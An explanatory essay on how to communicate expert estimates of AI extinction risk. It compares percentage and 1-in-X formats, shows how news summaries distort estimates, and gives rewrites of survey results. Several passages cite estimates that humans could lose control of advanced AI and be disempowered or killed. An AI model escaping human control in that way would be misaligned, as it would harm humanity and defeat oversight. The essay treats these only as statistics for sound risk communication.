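In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, estimated the chance that AI will kill all humans. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported the estimate as a percentage. McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) also used a percentage and added that the estimate covers the next decade. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) rewrote it as "better than one in ten".

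Other experts use 1-in-X ratios themselves. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put this risk at one in three. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's potential, so the term includes extinction and some outcomes people survive.

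Surveys usually report percentages. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Most of them answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

- The chance that future AI advances will cause this outcome, with no time limit, had a median of 5 percent (1,321 people).
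- The chance that human inability to control advanced AI will cause it, again with no time limit, had a median of 10 percent (661 people).
- The chance that future AI advances will cause it within 100 years had a median of 5 percent (655 people).

AI Impacts, which runs the survey, repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods lists the results as "coming soon".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures, from a panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026. The institute asked them about a different outcome, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of people die within five years.

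Some warnings contain no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term". A journalist would have to ask Christiano for a percentage before reporting one.

| Who | Chance | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 10 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Next 100 years |
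| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Next 100 years |
| Expert panel, 2026 (median, if AI progress is rapid) | 10% | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people | By 2100 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next 10 years |
| Turner, 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | Next 10 years |

Ord and Hubinger both used the number 10, but for periods of very different lengths. If the danger were the same in every decade, a 10 percent chance per decade would add up over a century to

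1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

Ord's 10 percent for the whole century would be about 1 percent per decade if the danger were constant, though someone could think that most of it lies in the next ten years. A reader who sees "10 percent" without a time period can't tell whether it covers a decade or a century.

### How estimates change when others repeat them

Small edits can change the meaning of an estimate. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) omits "more than" from Hubinger's estimate, which turns a minimum into a best guess. Someone who says "more than 10 percent" might believe 11 percent or 40 percent. Maxwell's summary also limits the estimate to a future "without proper safeguards", a condition missing from CBS News' summary. SmarterArticles' "better than one in ten" uses an odd word for a chance of extinction, but it keeps the minimum.

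Converting a ratio can add false precision. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes at one in six. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives this as 16.7 percent, with about 10 percentage points from AI. The arithmetic is correct, but the extra digit suggests that Ord could distinguish 16.7 percent from 16 or 18. "About 17 percent" would be closer to the original's precision. The paper also calls the figure a chance of human extinction, which is narrower than what Ord estimated.

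Writers also choose between the mean and the median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the mean estimate of extinction risk within 100 years was 14.4 percent in the 2023 survey. The median of the same 655 answers was 5 percent. Either figure is accurate if the writer says which one it is. But the mean is almost three times the median, while the 1-in-X format raised people's numerical estimates by only about a tenth in the 2018 experiments.

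### Do the health experiments apply to extinction?

None of the experiments discussed above compared two formats for an estimate of extinction risk from AI, so applying their results to AI is an inference.

The 1-in-X effect can occur with chances as large as those stated for AI extinction. Researchers have found it with "1 in 20" and "1 in 10", which match the survey's medians of 5 and 10 percent, and the 2018 experiments included a "1 in 3" like Turner's. The severity of the outcome may not matter much, since the effect was about as large for Ebola as for Lyme disease, though extinction is far worse than both.

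A more important difference is that extinction would happen once and to everyone, so neither number in "1 in 10" is a count of anything. Whether this matters depends on what causes the 1-in-X effect. If people react to the small denominator or to the familiar phrase "1 in", the effect should also occur with extinction. If they react because they can easily picture one unlucky person, it could be weaker, because extinction would not single anyone out.

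Readers could also misunderstand a 10 percent chance of extinction, for example by picturing one person in ten dying. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* describes a similar mistake involving the antidepressant fluoxetine. A doctor may tell patients that they have a "30–50% chance" of a sexual problem, meaning that 30 to 50 percent of patients develop one. Some patients may think that they will have problems in 30 percent of their own sexual encounters.

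With about 8 billion people alive, a 10 percent chance of extinction and the certain death of one person in ten imply the same average number of deaths:

0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million

But if 10 percent of people die, more than 7 billion survive, while a 10 percent chance of extinction is a 10 percent chance that nobody does. The fluoxetine example involves percentages, so avoiding "1 in 10" would not prevent this mistake. A clearer sentence would say what happens to everyone, as in "a 10 percent chance that AI kills every human".

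The expert panel's result is even easier to misread, because it gives a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people. Writing the death toll as "more than 800 million people at today's population" would make the two figures harder to confuse.

Participants in the health experiments also had little reason to doubt the number they read, but Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgment, and experts disagree widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists a figure below 0.01 percent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a TIME essay in which Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance at roughly 50 percent without claiming precision. If half of readers dismissed an estimate outright and the rest reacted like participants in the health experiments, the average effect would be half as large.

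Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same estimate but varying its format and source. Some participants would read that it came from a single researcher, and others that it was the median of a large survey. If the format effect were smaller when the estimate came from a single researcher, that would suggest that doubts about the source weaken the effect.

Expert disagreement is also hard to express in the 1-in-X format. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that individual experts' estimates run from effectively zero to near certainty. Zero can't be written as 1 in X, and neither can 90 percent if X is a whole number. Ranges are awkward too, because "5 to 20 percent" becomes "1 in 20 to 1 in 5". A writer who wants to show the spread of opinion will usually need percentages.

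### Writing to inform

The main professional guidance comes from medicine. In 2011 and again in 2014, Brian Zikmund-Fisher called for doctors to stop using the 1-in-X format. Between those dates, he and thirteen other researchers published *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*. It advises against the format "for all tasks" because people find ratios harder to understand when the bottom number varies, and because the format makes risks feel larger.

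The first reason is weak when a reader sees only one estimate, since "1 in 10" is easy to understand. It is much stronger when an article compares Ord's estimate with Turner's and the survey's. The second reason assumes that other formats give people a better impression of the danger, but there is no correct level of alarm about extinction to check this against. The guide also reports the consensus of a group of experts, who did not carry out a systematic review.

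Freeman and colleagues recommend mostly using percentages to tell people their risk of dying from COVID-19, but adding the expected number of deaths out of 10,000 "for balance", because that format makes the risk feel larger. According to the 2013 guide, giving both has no advantage. The two recommendations may reflect different goals, because a second format can balance a reader's impression without improving their understanding.

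Adding a frequency works less well for extinction, because "in 10 of 100 possible futures" sounds as though someone had counted the futures. A writer could instead give both sides of the estimate, as in "a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and a 90 percent chance that it does not". According to the guide, people can choose differently depending on whether they read about survival or death, so giving both sides avoids favouring one. This wording is extrapolated from medical advice and would need testing.

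The guide's rule about naming the group a figure covers can't apply to extinction. The writer can still give the period the figure covers, and should say whose estimate it is instead of naming a group.

Comparisons with familiar dangers are riskier. Ord's total of one in six equals the chance of dying in Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, but that comparison also brings in the image of a gun. Freeman and colleagues found comparisons with people's other risks less helpful than other kinds of context, and warn that audiences can see comparisons between very different risks as manipulative.

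If an expert used a 1-in-X ratio, a writer can keep it and add the percentage, as in "Ord put the chance at 1 in 10 (10 percent)". This preserves the expert's wording and makes the estimate easier to compare with others.

### Writing to persuade

A campaigner may want readers to feel the danger more strongly. Pighin and colleagues give this some support, because they hold that doctors may sometimes choose a format to steer patients towards well-being. Someone who thinks AI companies are taking reckless risks might argue that "1 in 10" steers the public towards well-being in the same way.

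The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a doctor and a patient usually both want the patient to be healthy, and they often agree on which choice is safer. AI researchers have disagreed about which choice is safer. When Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower rate than the current one and 38 percent chose a faster one. Opinion may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't measure a change precisely.

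A stronger objection is that some people may find a message less trustworthy if it is meant to persuade them. Freeman and colleagues raise this possibility but don't estimate how much trust a writer might lose. Warnings about AI already meet suspicion. Scientific American covered the 2023 survey under the title *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* and reported critics' view that speculation about the far future distracts from harms that AI causes today. If an advocate chose "1 in 10" because it sounds worse, critics could fairly call that exaggeration.

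The advocate can reply that no format is neutral. Percentages got the lowest ratings in Freeman and colleagues' experiments, so writing "10 percent" may make the danger feel smaller. Freeman and colleagues similarly say that it is "hard, if not impossible" to inform people by adding context to a number without also persuading them.

This reply shows that writers can't avoid influencing readers, but not that they may choose whichever format pushes readers in the direction they want. Writers can check their choice by asking whether they would use the same format for a number that hurt their case. An advocate who writes "a 1 in 10 chance of extinction" but "a 10 percent chance of curing most diseases" fails this check. So does a company that gives the benefits of its products as 1-in-X ratios and the dangers as percentages.

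In an openly argued essay, "1 in 10" seems acceptable if the source, outcome and period are accurate. The 1-in-X format is not deceptive in itself, and by one count, 45.7 percent of the numerical statements on the UK National Health Service website use it. It would probably help the advocate only slightly, since in imagined health decisions it led to about 7 additional cautious choices per 100 people.

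### Rewriting a survey result

Gizmodo summarised the 2023 survey by writing that "there's a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The sentence uses a percentage, but it has other problems:

- It gives the middle of many different answers as if it were a single shared estimate.
- It combines two questions. The one about losing control of AI had a median of 10 percent, not 5.
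- It mentions only extinction, although the questions also covered severe disempowerment. AI Impacts says it isn't clear how much of the estimated chance concerns literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low.
- It gives no period.

A better version also needs to show how much the answers varied. For the 100-year question, Grace and colleagues report an interquartile range of 19.9 percentage points, which is the gap between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranked list. The lower answer must be between 0 and the median of 5 percent, so the upper one is between 19.9 and 24.9 percent. This means about a quarter of respondents gave 20 percent or more.

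The sentence could become:

In a 2023 survey, 655 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median estimate was 5 percent, and about a quarter gave 20 percent or more.

A longer article could add that only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the survey. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI.

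The survey also found that half of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance. Readers can easily confuse the share of people (half) with the chance they gave (at least 10 percent), especially as Grace and colleagues also report that one in ten participants gave at least a 25 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Writing both in the same format, as in "1 in 2 researchers gave at least a 1 in 10 chance", would probably make the confusion worse.

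"Half" is also accurate for only one of the questions. Across the three extinction questions and a broader one about "extremely bad" outcomes, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent. The highest figure, 51.4 percent (340 of 661 people), must come from the question about losing control. The other two extinction questions had medians of 5 percent, so at least half of the people who answered them gave 5 percent or less.

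A neutral version could use counts for the people and a percentage for the chance:

In a 2023 survey, 661 AI researchers estimated the chance that humans will be unable to control advanced AI and will go extinct or suffer a similarly severe loss of power as a result. Of these, 340 gave 10 percent or more. The question set no time limit. On three similar questions, a smaller share of researchers gave 10 percent or more.

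The phrase "or more" needs care because "more than 10 percent" excludes people who answered exactly 10. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) states that roughly 40 percent of the survey's respondents gave a chance greater than 10 percent. One sentence in Grace and colleagues' paper also uses "greater than", although their chart shows the share who gave "10% or higher". The median answer to the question about control was 10 percent, so at most half of respondents can have given more than that. The figure of 51.4 percent must therefore include people who answered exactly 10.

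The writer should also describe the people who gave the estimate. Epoch AI reports that three quarters of the participants in a forecasting survey put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI above 10 percent. It loosely describes them as junior AI professionals with views fairly common in the AI safety community, so calling them "most experts" would be misleading.

### Putting risks of different sizes on one scale

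The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress. The table converts the median expert's answers into the other formats.

| By | AI progress | Percentage | 1-in-X | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Slow | 0.08% | 1 in 1,250 | 8 |
| 2030 | Rapid | 1% | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 2050 | Slow | 1% | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 2050 | Rapid | 5% | 1 in 20 | 500 |
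| 2100 | Slow | 2% | 1 in 50 | 200 |
| 2100 | Rapid | 10% | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |

The 1-in-X column is the hardest to compare because its denominator changes. Percentages work well here because five of the six are whole numbers. Ratios out of 10,000 avoid the decimal in 0.08 percent, but according to the 2013 guide, people understand and remember ratios out of 100 more easily. A denominator of 10,000 is more useful when most of the chances are below 1 percent, as they were for many people who caught COVID-19.

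The institute summarises these results as a roughly fivefold increase in risk when AI progress is rapid. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the chance rises by a factor of 12.5, which is less than one percentage point. The 2013 guide warns that relative changes tend to make risks feel larger and recommends giving the absolute figures. For 2100, a writer could say that the chance rises "from 2 percent to 10 percent", which shows both the size of the increase and the level it reaches.

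The institute also switches formats in its text. It estimates that if a smaller AI disaster happens by 2050, there is a 50 percent chance it will happen by 2035 and a "one-in-four chance" it will happen by 2031. Writing "25 percent" would make the two chances easier to compare.

A single denominator works less well when chances differ enormously. The lifetime chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, or 0.03 in 10,000. Using a denominator of one million makes that about 3 in one million, but a 10 percent chance becomes 100,000 in one million. Designers sometimes put such chances on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the chance by ten, but Freeman and colleagues note that it is unclear whether people can judge relative sizes on such a scale. It may be simpler to write that a 10 percent chance is about 30,000 times as large as the lifetime chance of dying from lightning.

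A shared scale can also make estimates of different things look comparable. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" and the panel's 10 percent would appear next to each other in a ranked list, although Hubinger's is for the death of everyone within ten years and the panel's is for the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Such a list therefore needs columns for the outcome and the period.
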